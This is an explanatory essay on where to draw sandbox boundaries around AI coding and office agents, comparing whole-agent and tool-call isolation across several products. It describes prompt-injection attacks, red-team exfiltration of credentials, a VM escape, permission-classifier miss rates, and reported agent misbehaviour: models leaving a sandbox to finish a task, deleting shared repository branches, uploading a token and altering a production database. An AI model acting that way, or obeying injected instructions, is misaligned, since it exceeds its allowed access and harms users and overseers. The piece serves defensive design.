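# Where to draw the isolation boundary between an AI agent's reasoning and its actions

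## The parts of an agent and the places a boundary can run

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools and see the results. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read and edit files and run commands; other agents browse the web or work through an inbox. Nobody can predict every command a model will ask for, so people who deploy agents usually run some part of the system in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code inside it can reach. The isolation boundary is the line between what the agent can reach and what it cannot. Software or hardware outside the model enforces this boundary, so enforcement does not depend on the model behaving well.

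An agent consists of several programs, often on several machines, together with passwords, records and a user's files. An isolation boundary can enclose nearly all of this, or only the commands the model generates. Its placement determines which of these things the agent can damage or leak if something goes wrong.

### One turn of a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single turn of Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal on the user's machine. A turn is everything that happens between the user's message and the final reply.

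Suppose a user asks Codex for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The message goes first to the harness, the program that calls the model, passes on its tool calls and returns the results in a loop. The harness combines the user's message with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the current folder into a request. It sends the request over the network to the model server, along with a credential (a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system). The server normally belongs to OpenAI, though a user can point Codex at any other server with the same interface.

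The server runs the model and streams back a reply. In Bolin's example, the reply contains some reasoning and a tool call, which is only structured text requesting an action. This one gives the name of a tool ("shell"), a command that prints the README, and the folder to run it in. Nothing has touched the user's disk yet. The harness then runs the command, appends the output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the server. The model may then request an edit, and after that a test run. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool call.

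The harness, or a tool it calls, does everything that has an effect outside the conversation, so the model never opens a file itself.

Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers run outside the sandbox, and Bolin leaves those servers to provide their own safeguards. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.) The harness also describes the sandbox in the prompt, including which folders the model may write to. This description helps the model avoid trying actions the sandbox would block, but it doesn't enforce the limits.

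An agent's conversation has to be stored between calls, in a session log that records its model calls, tool calls and results. According to *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026), Codex keeps each conversation in an SQLite database so that a user can close the program and resume or roll back the conversation later. SQLite stores its data in an ordinary file, so the record sits on the same machine as the agent. The record is also incomplete. In Bolin's example, the model's reasoning comes back as a short summary plus an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can open. A monitor is a person or program that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. If it ran on the user's side, it could read only the summary of the reasoning.

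Credentials are stored in more places than most people remember. The harness holds the one for the model server, and the rest of the machine may hold keys for other services the user has logged in to. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for builders, lists ten kinds of files that commonly contain secrets, including those that store cloud access keys and Git passwords, and the `.env` files that developers keep inside the project itself. Even an agent with read-only permission can obtain these secrets.

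On a laptop, the harness, the sandbox, the session log and the credentials usually share one machine, and only the model runs elsewhere. Hosted products differ. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post of May 2026, says that when Claude writes and runs code on the chat site claude.ai, all of it happens on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only as long as the session. An organisation that runs an open model itself can put everything in one place. Red Hat, a software company that promotes a sandboxing product with NVIDIA, tested agents on the same cluster that served their models.

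None of this changes what the model server receives. Anthropic points out in its guide to sandbox environments for Claude Code that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox.

### Where the boundary can go

Whole-agent isolation puts the harness and the code it runs in one sandbox, with the model server outside. Tool-call isolation keeps the harness outside and sends only actions into the sandbox. Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, calls these "agent in sandbox" and "sandbox as tool". Chase writes for LangChain, whose agent framework supports both.

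The harness needs a key to call the model server. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the key has to be there too, unless something outside adds it to each request. Under tool-call isolation, the key can stay outside with the harness, away from the code the model writes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that moved from one shared container to tool-call isolation, with the session log kept separate from both the harness and the sandbox.

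Where the boundary runs can depend on how the user starts the agent. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands and the processes they start, but its file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments) run directly on the host machine, outside the sandbox. For that reason, Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs. If the user instead launches Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine, the same restrictions apply to all of these parts and to shell commands.

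Besides choosing where the harness runs, a builder can control credentials and egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox. An allowlist names the destinations the sandbox may contact and blocks all others. A secret-injection proxy runs outside the sandbox and adds credentials to permitted requests, so code inside never sees them. Either control works whether the sandbox contains the whole agent or receives only tool calls. In one configuration from Anthropic's deployment guide, Claude Code runs in a container with no network connection except a socket to a proxy on the host. The proxy can apply the allowlist, add the credentials and log the traffic.

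Without a sandbox, network rules don't protect files on the disk, because an agent can delete them without using the network. If a sandbox has an open network, the agent can send out any data it can read. Most serious designs therefore combine one of the two harness placements with some control over egress.

Red Hat also lists three "modes", but its list has no separate entry for network and credential control. The first mode sandboxes the entire agent. The other two isolate tool calls, and differ in whether a platform or the developer's own framework runs the loop and manages the sandboxes. Red Hat calls the developer-run version a reasonable starting point that enterprises should outgrow, because the harness stays exposed with full access to credentials. Red Hat has a commercial interest in this advice, since its product covers all three modes. But the weakness is real, because tool-call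 isolation protects the harness from the code in the sandbox without limiting what the harness itself can do.

### Kinds of wall

All these placements need an isolation mechanism to enforce them, and these mechanisms differ mainly in how they handle the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs make system calls to the kernel to open files, start processes or send traffic. When sandboxed code makes those calls to the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel may let the code escape the sandbox.

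The lightest boundary is a process sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. An ordinary program runs on an ordinary machine, but the operating system refuses certain requests from the program. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the workspace, and it denies them network access by default.

A container gives the code its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network, but the code still runs on the host's kernel. How well this isolates the code depends on the settings. A builder can remove nearly all of the container's privileges, or mistakenly mount a folder of cloud keys into it.

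gVisor adds a layer between container and kernel. It intercepts system calls and handles most of them in its own code, so an attacker would need a flaw in gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. Pure computation runs at full speed. Simple system calls take about twice as long, and Anthropic puts the slowdown for work that opens and closes many files at anywhere from ten to two hundred times, which a coding agent with a large project would certainly notice.

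A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware that a program called the hypervisor simulates or partitions, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. Full virtual machines are slow to start, but Firecracker, a stripped-down variety, can boot in under 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

| Wall | What it shares with the host | Cost in speed | Where Anthropic uses it |
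| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The kernel, and any files that the rules leave open | Very low | Claude Code's shell commands |
| Container | The kernel, and any folders that the builder mounts | Low | An example setup for unattended Claude Code |
| gVisor | The kernel, but mostly out of direct reach | Medium to high | Code execution in claude.ai |
| Virtual machine | The physical machine and the hypervisor | High | Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work |

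The order from weakest to strongest is rough. In its guide, Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" if set up correctly. It warns that a virtual machine is not automatically safer, because its strength depends on the hypervisor and the code that emulates hardware devices. Experience so far also suggests that builders can worry too much about this choice. Across its three products, Anthropic found that the standard isolation layers worked and that the failures came in the parts its own engineers had built around them.

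### What is at stake, and who might cause the harm

Credentials are the first part to isolate, because a stolen one works from any machine and keeps working after the session ends. In Anthropic's early design for its hosted agents, an attacker who obtained the tokens in the container could have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

The next asset is the user data an agent needs to read to be useful, such as source code, documents and mail. Another is other people's systems, which an agent on a company network can often reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database.

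Monitors are also assets, as are the logs and permission rules they depend on. An agent that can edit its own permission file or switch off logging can remove the evidence of everything else it does. The last asset is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model. When a developer rents a model over the network, the weights are on someone else's server, far from the sandbox. They are closer when an organisation hosts its own model, and they may get closer still. Ben Guo of Zo Computer, whom Chase quotes, keeps the harness apart from the sandbox partly because he expects it will someday make sense to run the harness on a GPU machine, the kind that runs models.

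Anthropic sorts the sources of risk into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack. Misuse can be malicious, but much more often a user runs a destructive command without understanding it or tells the agent to skip an annoying check.

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. It rarely looks sinister; for example, the agent deletes something that seemed to be in the way, uses a credential it found that was meant for another job, or mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. Anthropic says it has not seen a model pursue a goal of its own in practice, though it tests each release for this. It also reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task. It is not clear that more capable models reduce this risk, because they make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways to complete a task that nobody thought to forbid.

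External attacks include ordinary hacking of the harness or the proxy. The attack specific to agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to send the last month of internal messages. When the user tells the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without targeting anyone in particular.

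These sources call for different remedies in training and product design, but a boundary works the same way on all of them. If a credential never enters the sandbox, no careless user, overeager model or instruction hidden in an email can extract it from there.

### Why approvals and training do not replace a boundary

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and became less attentive as they saw more of them. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. The August post gives better evidence from a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway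 through, swapped the text of one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, but that doesn't easily explain why refusals declined over a session.

Auto mode delegates approvals to a classifier, a second model that reads the user's messages and the proposed tool call and decides whether to block it. In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of overeager ones, which go further than the user would have wanted. The 17% is about nine misses out of 52 real incidents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated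 an earlier remark by the user as consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate, largely because file edits went unreviewed.

Training a model to resist prompt injection has gone further. Anthropic reported in May that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and in 5 to 6% of cases when the attacker had 100 tries and could adapt. A 0.1% rate is very good for one user with one suspicious web page, but it means that an email sent to a thousand inboxes would succeed once on average.

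Results for later models depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. In September, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts and in 1.0% of cases within 15 attempts. An automated attacker trained on the same coding scenarios used in the test, with 200 tries at each, succeeded against the same model in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Extra software that screens incoming text for injections reduced this to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. Anthropic calls the set-up deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom know their target so well and risk detection each time they try. But only 0.3% of attempts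 on the same test succeeded against an older model, Claude Sonnet 5, so a newer release is not necessarily safer by this measure.

This training also does little to stop attacks that trick the user into giving the harmful instruction. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent a cloud credential to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped it, either a file boundary around the credential or an egress control on the upload.

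Approvals and training are still worth the effort. In the August study, the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands that testers mostly approved. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those under auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the users and their tasks. All the figures also come from the company that sells the product. Even with these caveats, a defence that stops most bad actions is useful, especially against harm inside the boundary, which a sandbox does not prevent. For example, an agent with write access to a project can ruin it. But such a defence cannot limit the damage from the actions it misses.

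Anthropic advises matching the strength of the isolation boundary to the user's ability to judge what the agent is about to do. Claude Code's typical user is a developer who can read a shell command, so the product combines a light process sandbox with approvals for whatever falls outside it. The sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%, which leaves users fewer decisions to get wrong. Claude Cowork's typical user is an office worker who can't be expected to assess shell commands, so the code runs in a virtual machine whose limits always apply. The advice is sensible, but the August study suggests it is optimistic about developers, who may be able to read a command but still not read the fiftieth one of the afternoon. For long or unattended sessions, it seems safer to choose the boundary as if nobody were reading the prompts.

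## Putting the whole agent inside the boundary

Running the harness itself inside the sandbox is the most direct way to limit everything an unwatched agent does, not only its shell commands. The builder then has a single boundary to define and doesn't have to sort tools into safe and dangerous ones. But everything the harness needs, including a way to call the model, must either be inside the sandbox or be reachable through an opening in the boundary.

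### Browser Use's control plane

Browser Use sells agents that operate web browsers, and it runs millions of them. *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) describes how the company started with tool-call isolation and later abandoned it. Its first agents only operated a browser, and each ran in its own short-lived process on AWS with no access to secrets. When the company began letting agents write and run Python and shell commands, it ran that code in a separate sandbox that the agent called as a tool.

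Cundric says security was fine under this arrangement, but the agent loop ran in the same backend as the company's API. Every backend deployment killed all running agents, and an agent that used a lot of memory slowed down the API. The company therefore moved the loop for operational reasons. Giving the loop its own servers, still outside the sandbox, would presumably have solved both problems, so these problems don't by themselves show that the loop belongs in the sandbox with the code.

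In the February 2026 design, each agent gets its own micro-VM, a stripped-down virtual machine, built with Unikraft. When the machine starts, it receives three environment variables (named values that an operating system passes to a program): a session token, a session ID and the address of the control plane. The token is a credential only for the control plane. The machine holds no AWS keys, database passwords or keys for model providers.

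The control plane is a service outside the micro-VM that holds all the real credentials. Each request from the sandbox carries the session token. The control plane checks that the session is still active, then performs the operation with its own credentials. For a model call, the harness sends only the new messages. The control plane fetches the rest of the conversation from its database, sends the full conversation to the model provider and returns the reply. It also enforces a cap on costs. Because the history is stored outside the micro-VM, the company can kill a micro-VM in the middle of a task and start another that picks up the conversation where it stopped.

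Files take a different route. The agent works in a workspace folder, and a sync program watches that folder and sends the paths of changed files to the control plane. The control plane issues upload links, which the sandbox uses to send the files directly to Amazon's storage. Downloads work the same way in reverse. Because each link works only for that session, a leaked link is far less useful to an attacker than a leaked AWS key.

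The same software image runs in an ordinary Docker container on developers' laptops and in the company's evaluations. In both settings, the harness can replace the control plane with a substitute that calls the model directly and keeps the history in memory. This is convenient, but tests in that configuration provide little evidence about the boundary that protects the company in production.

### What the generated code can reach

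The main weakness of whole-agent isolation is that the code the model writes runs in the same sandbox as the harness and everything the harness holds. Browser Use takes some precautions before any agent code runs. It compiles the harness's Python source into bytecode, a form meant for the machine, and deletes the source files. The startup program loads the bytecode as root, the administrator account, then permanently gives up those privileges. It also copies the three environment variables into its own memory and deletes the originals, so a command that lists the environment won't show them.

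Deleting source files and environment variables still leaves the program's logic in the bytecode and the token in the memory of a process on the same machine, so one could object that it is not a real barrier. Browser Use doesn't dispute this, and treats the deletions as extra obstacles. It argues that the token is useless outside the micro-VM's private network, and that the micro-VM has no permissions on that network except to talk to the control plane.

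That reply deals well with theft of the token but less well with its misuse from inside the boundary. Generated code that got hold of the token could presumably do whatever the harness can do: call the model up to the cost cap, ask for links to the session's files, or add messages to the stored conversation. The control plane would receive a valid token either way. The design does limit the damage to one session, whereas the tokens in the single container that Anthropic abandoned for its hosted agents could open new sessions. But a session also contains the customer's task and files, so Cundric's statement that an agent should have "nothing worth stealing and nothing worth preserving" is a fair description of Browser Use's own secrets but less so of the customer's data.

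### The move to AgentCore

About six months later, the company replaced Unikraft with AgentCore, an AWS service that starts and schedules a micro-VM for each session. Cundric writes in *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that the company kept the principle of holding all outside credentials in the control plane and none in the sandbox. Several details of the boundary changed, though not all in the same direction.

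Token handling became stricter. The machine now permanently stores only the control plane's address, and each request supplies the session token, session ID and run settings. No token remains on the machine between runs, but generated code still shares the machine with a token during a run.

The sandbox also became less disposable. Each session has a one-gigabyte workspace that survives when the machine stops after 15 idle minutes or reaches its eight-hour limit. The workspace disappears only after 14 idle days or when the company releases a new version of the runtime. It holds the agent's own state database, so resuming a session takes little work, and the control plane stores enough data to rebuild the session if the workspace is gone. Durable storage also creates a security risk. Anthropic warns that if injected instructions reach a persistent workspace or memory file, the agent loads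 them again each time it starts.

The biggest change is in network access. Cundric still writes that the control plane is the agent's only way to communicate outside its machine, but the network rules in the same post also permit public HTTPS, which the sandbox needs to reach remote browsers and use the upload links. An outsider would still have trouble using a stolen token, because the control plane has an internal address. But code in the sandbox could send the customer's files to a public website without going through the control plane. The February design already had a small exception of this kind, because it allowed direct uploads to storage.

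### Wrapping Claude Code from the outside

Browser Use wrote its harness to fit its isolation boundary. Most developers use a harness that someone else wrote, so they have to put the boundary around it without changing it. Anthropic documents several ways to do this for Claude Code.

The lightest option is a sandbox runtime, a package still in beta that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire Claude Code process. By default it blocks network access and nearly all file writes, so the user has to let the harness write to the project folder, a folder for temporary files, and Claude Code's configuration files, and connect to the model provider. Users who sign in with an account also have to allow connections to Anthropic's login servers.

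Running the harness and the agent under the same rules also exposes configuration files. The harness has to write to some of them, so the agent can too. A session could leave behind a hook, a permission rule or an MCP server that takes effect the next time the user starts Claude Code, perhaps without a sandbox. Anthropic tells users to block writes to the paths from which Claude Code loads these settings. The runtime protects some risky files by default, including the scripts that Git runs automatically. On Linux, however, it lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect those in a repository that the agent creates later in the session. Anthropic advises users to review every writable path after an unattended run.

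A dev container, a Docker container managed by a code editor, gives Claude Code a separate file system with the project mounted in it. Anthropic publishes an example with a firewall that enforces an allowlist. Organisations that already run containers can use their own images, and those whose security policy requires a separate kernel can use a virtual machine. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, Claude Code runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token. Anthropic says that anyone who switches off all permission prompts should always use a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

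Claude Code itself can enforce only the narrower, built-in sandbox for shell commands. A company can include a dev container in its repository, but developers can still start Claude Code outside it. To require one of the wider boundaries, the company has to use device-management software that stops people from installing or running Claude Code outside that boundary.

### NVIDIA's case for starting inside

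NVIDIA argues that this order of events matters in general, and that something other than the harness has to set up the boundary before the harness starts. In March 2026, it launched OpenShell, an open-source runtime that can run Claude Code, Codex and other agents unmodified in sandboxes. Its August post, *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, gives the fullest version of the argument.

If the sandbox is a tool that a running harness may call, the agent may fail to call it, and NVIDIA holds that a control the agent can decline to invoke is not effective. So the harness should start inside the sandbox, along with its plugins, its MCP servers and any other code the model directs. Subagents get their own sandboxes, with limits they can't exceed. NVIDIA adds that some newer harnesses let developers replace even core behaviour with plugins. Such a harness is poorly suited to enforcing a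 rule against its own modification.

The argument works well against a set-up where the sandboxed shell is one tool among several and the others act directly on the host. It is weaker against a harness that sends every action into the sandbox, because the model cannot choose where its actions run. Its strength also depends largely on whether the agent can alter the harness. An agent with a fixed set of tools cannot easily do so, but the worry is realistic for the agents NVIDIA designed OpenShell for, which run for hours or days, install new skills and write their own tools. NVIDIA promotes OpenShell, and here it argues from design without offering a comparative test.

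NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor program that starts first in each sandbox. It fetches the policy from a gateway outside the sandbox, applies the limits on files and processes, and only then launches the agent as a restricted process. The agent's ordinary traffic goes through a proxy that checks the destination and the program making the request. Model calls take a separate route, so the agent never receives the provider's credential. Network rules and credentials can change while the agent works, but changing the limits on files and processes requires recreating the sandbox.

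This version put the supervisor in the same sandbox as the agent it restricts. The supervisor also received credentials from the gateway, so an agent that broke out of its restricted process might have been able to steal them. In NVIDIA's more recent documentation, OpenShell creates the agent's workload and a separate supervisor, connected by a protected channel, and the supervisor confirms that the boundary is in place before it starts the agent. This looks like the better arrangement. The harness still shares its environment with the code it runs, but according to NVIDIA that environment holds only placeholder credentials, which OpenShell exchanges for real ones when a request goes to an approved destination.

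### Claude Cowork moves its loop out, then back in

Claude Cowork has used both placements. In the first version, the whole agent ran in a full virtual machine on the user's desktop. Cowork mounted the workspace folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude settings, and according to Anthropic, nothing else on the host was visible from inside. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine received a limited token for each session. The harness ran as an ordinary Linux user, and no outside process could grant it exceptions.

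The weak point was reliability. If the virtual machine failed to start, the harness could not run, and Claude could not reply, even to help with the error. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists two mundane causes of such failures that can still affect local sessions on Windows. One is a stopped background service. The other occurs when Windows saves new content to a second drive and the download of the virtual machine's image crosses from one drive to the other.

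Anthropic fixed this by running the agent loop on the host and keeping only code execution in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine won't start, Cowork can still talk to the user and use its file and web tools, but it reports "workspace unavailable" for shell commands. Anthropic says this change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still enforces file and network controls over the code the agent executes.

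This description of the design is fair for executed code, but it leaves out what else the harness does. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local sessions read and write files in connected folders, fetch web pages and run local MCP servers directly on the device. The virtual machine doesn't limit any of these actions. Instead, a permission system in the application enforces the folder rules and the organisation's network settings. If a prompt injection leads the agent to request a file outside the connected folders through its file tool, the barrier is now a check in Cowork's own code instead of a hypervisor.

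Checks of this kind are easy to get slightly wrong. For example, Anthropic notes that the software has to resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, before it compares a path with the permitted folder. Anthropic's past failures came in its custom components, so replacing a hypervisor with custom permission code for a whole class of actions has a larger downside than "minimal" suggests. Anthropic offers no measurement of how much larger.

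The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports a July 2026 demonstration by researchers at Accomplish AI, in which an agent inside Cowork's virtual machine read and wrote files all over the host Mac. The boundary failed at the file share, which gave the virtual machine a writable connection to the entire host file system. Only permissions inside the guest kept the agent out of those files, and a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel let the agent bypass them. The file controls behind Anthropic's "minimal" verdict therefore did not hold on these Macs. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 macOS users were exposed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix, though the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default.

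This finding doesn't favour either placement of the loop, because the agent could have reached the same files through the share even if the harness had run inside that virtual machine.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. The servers were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the machine could break the software they depended on. Some could not work there because they needed to connect to another program on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats a local MCP server like any other software the user chooses to install, and administrators can switch them off on managed devices. The reasons for the move are sound, but a tool call to one of these servers now takes effect on the user's own computer, so protection depends on the quality of the server and of the decision to allow it.

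By October 2026, Cowork's default had returned to whole-agent isolation, this time on Anthropic's servers. The loop and the code run together in a sandbox that exists for one session. The only credentials it holds are session tokens that expire within hours, and all its traffic passes through a proxy that it cannot reconfigure. Connectors link Claude to services such as a user's mail. Their tokens stay outside the sandbox, and Anthropic's servers make the calls to those services. A faulty Windows service on the user's laptop can no longer stop such a session from starting.

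A cloud session can still reach the user's device when a task needs it. Requests for local files go through the desktop app, which gives access only to folders the user has connected and checks each call against the user's permissions. Local MCP servers still run on the device. The new default therefore puts a firm boundary around the agent but relies on the desktop app's checks to protect the laptop. It also reduces privacy, because Anthropic's servers now process any local file the agent opens.

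### What it costs to run

Browser Use moved its loop into the sandbox to improve reliability, and Anthropic moved Cowork's loop out for the same reason. Their choices differed mostly because of who can repair the sandbox. A hosting company can replace a failed machine within a second, but an office worker with a broken virtual machine is stuck. That probably also explains why isolating the whole agent became practical again for Cowork once Anthropic ran the machines.

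Boot time matters less than it used to. Browser Use's Unikraft machines started in under a second and suspended when idle, so an agent waiting for its next task cost almost nothing. AgentCore likewise charges only for active sessions. A full virtual machine on a desktop is heavier, and Anthropic lists VM startup as the main overhead of Cowork's local design.

The control plane adds a network hop to each operation that passes through it. Cundric considers this delay negligible compared with the model's response time, which is believable for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for the model. Operating the system is a heavier burden. Browser Use now deploys three services instead of one, and because every agent depends on the control plane, the company runs several copies of it and adds more as the load rises. Using OpenShell across a company requires a similar commitment. LeMagIT's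 *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) welcomes the familiar components in NVIDIA's reference architecture but says the cost and management effort look considerable for now.

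## Isolating only the tool calls

Whereas Browser Use moved its harness into the sandbox, Anthropic moved the harness out of the sandbox in Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service where customers define agents and send them long tasks, and Anthropic runs the loop. The first version kept everything in one container. By April 2026, when Anthropic described the redesign in *Scaling Managed Agents*, only the tool calls ran in the sandbox.

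### What went wrong in one container

The original container held the harness, the session log and Claude's working files. It was easy to build because file edits were ordinary system calls on a local disk and nobody had to design interfaces between services.

Anthropic had to keep every container running, because if one crashed, its session was lost. If one froze, an engineer had to revive it with very little information, because a harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, the engineer had to open a shell inside the container. But the container often held a customer's data, so in practice Anthropic could hardly debug the service.

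Customers ran into a different limit because the harness was built to run in the same container as whatever Claude worked on. A company that wanted Claude to work on systems in its own private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness itself.

The container also held credentials alongside the code Claude wrote, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic could have given the container weaker tokens, but it didn't want to rely on them. Choosing the limits means guessing what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that guess gets less reliable as models improve. This worry is reasonable but not decisive, since Browser Use and the cloud version of Cowork both accept a limited token inside the sandbox.

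### Replacing a crashed sandbox or harness

The redesign splits the service into a harness, a sandbox and a session log, any of which Anthropic can replace without changing the others. The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, by sending the name of an action and its input, and gets back a string.

Suppose Claude asks to run a project's tests and the container crashes halfway through. The harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, much as it would for a mistyped command. If Claude retries, a new container starts from a standard configuration and runs the tests.

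A harness crash is just as easy to recover from. As it works, the harness writes each event to a session log stored outside it. After a crash, Anthropic starts a new harness and gives it the session's ID. The new harness fetches the log and continues from the last event, so it doesn't need anything from the old one's memory.

Long tasks outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the harness has to summarise or drop older material. The log keeps the full record, and the harness can retrieve any part of it.

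However, the log restores only the conversation, not the disk. Edits that existed only in a failed container are presumably lost, and Claude has to redo them. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says that Anthropic saves a checkpoint of the container when a session goes idle. This protects work between tasks better than work in the middle of one.

The main security gain is that the code Claude writes no longer runs in the same environment as the harness, the log or the credentials, which are now kept in a vault outside the sandbox. The code can still ruin the files it was given to work on.

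### What the latency figures measure

Time to first token is how long a session takes to produce the first piece of a reply after accepting work. Anthropic reports that the redesign cut the median time by roughly 60% and the 95th percentile, which describes the slowest sessions, by over 90%.

In the old design, every session had to wait for its container to copy the code repository, start its processes and fetch pending events before the model could begin, even if the session would never run a command. In the new design, the model starts as soon as the harness gets the pending events from the log, and a session waits for a container only if it needs one.

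These figures measure only speed at the start of a session, so they don't show whether the design is more secure. An agent that needs a container may still have to wait for it later, and each file edit now crosses a boundary between services instead of going straight to a local disk. Anthropic doesn't report how much time this adds. A company whose machines already start quickly would also save much less time. Browser Use's micro-VMs, for example, started in under a second with the harness inside them.

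### What becomes harder with the loop outside

Luzzardi, in *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox*, describes the same choice at Mendral, a startup whose agent serves dozens of engineers in one organisation. A loop held in a backend server's memory dies whenever the company deploys new code. This problem had led Browser Use to put its loop inside the sandbox. Mendral ran into it too, but kept its loop outside and made it restartable. Each turn is a step in Inngest, a service that saves progress after every step, so a new server can carry on where the old one stopped. Frequent deployments alone are therefore not a good reason to put the harness in the sandbox.

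Mendral suspends the sandbox whenever the agent is thinking or waiting for a test run. Its sandbox provider, Blaxel, can resume a suspended sandbox in 25 milliseconds. Mendral couldn't do this if the harness ran inside the sandbox, because suspending the sandbox would also suspend the agent's loop.

Files caused more trouble. Off-the-shelf harnesses such as Claude Code rely on a local disk to store skills (reusable instructions) and memories (notes the agent writes for later). Mendral put these in a database because they would disappear with a disposable sandbox and several engineers' sessions need to share them. The agent still has one tool for reading files and one for writing them, and the harness routes each request to the database or the sandbox based on the file's path.

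Shell commands bypass this arrangement. If the agent searches its memory folder from the shell, the command looks on the sandbox's own disk, where no such folder exists. Mendral tells the model not to do this and scans commands for attempts, but Luzzardi admits that neither measure always works. The company also can't run Claude Code unmodified, and has to catch up whenever a new feature relies on a local disk.

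Permission rules are still needed once the credentials are outside the sandbox, although Luzzardi argues that there is then no permission model left to enforce. The harness still uses those credentials to run the model's tool calls. An injected instruction may be unable to steal a database key from the sandbox, but it could still lead the model to send a harmful query through the harness, and a permission rule would have to block that query.

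OpenAI recommends the same split to developers who use its Agents SDK, a library for building agents. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) says developers should assume that attackers will try prompt injection and data theft, and that separating the harness from the sandbox helps keep credentials away from code the model writes. The developer's application runs the harness, which handles logins, billing, audit logs and human review. The sandbox holds the files and runs the commands. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes running the harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes, but warns that this puts orchestration and the model's commands inside the same boundary.

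A better way to recover from a lost disk is to use the SDK's snapshots, which can save the workspace and fill a new sandbox with it. A snapshot is separate from the harness's saved state and leaves out any remote storage the developer has attached to the workspace.

The strength of the boundary depends on a setting. The same agent can run in a temporary workspace on the developer's own computer, in a Docker container or with a hosted provider. OpenAI suggests starting with the local workspace, which makes sense for a first test. But success there doesn't show that the agent can work within the limits of a real sandbox, and the developer has to remember to change the setting.

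### The loop at the provider, the tools at the customer

Once the harness reaches the sandbox over a network, the two can belong to different organisations. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced self-hosted sandboxes. Anthropic still runs the agent loop, but tool calls run on the customer's machines or at a provider such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel.

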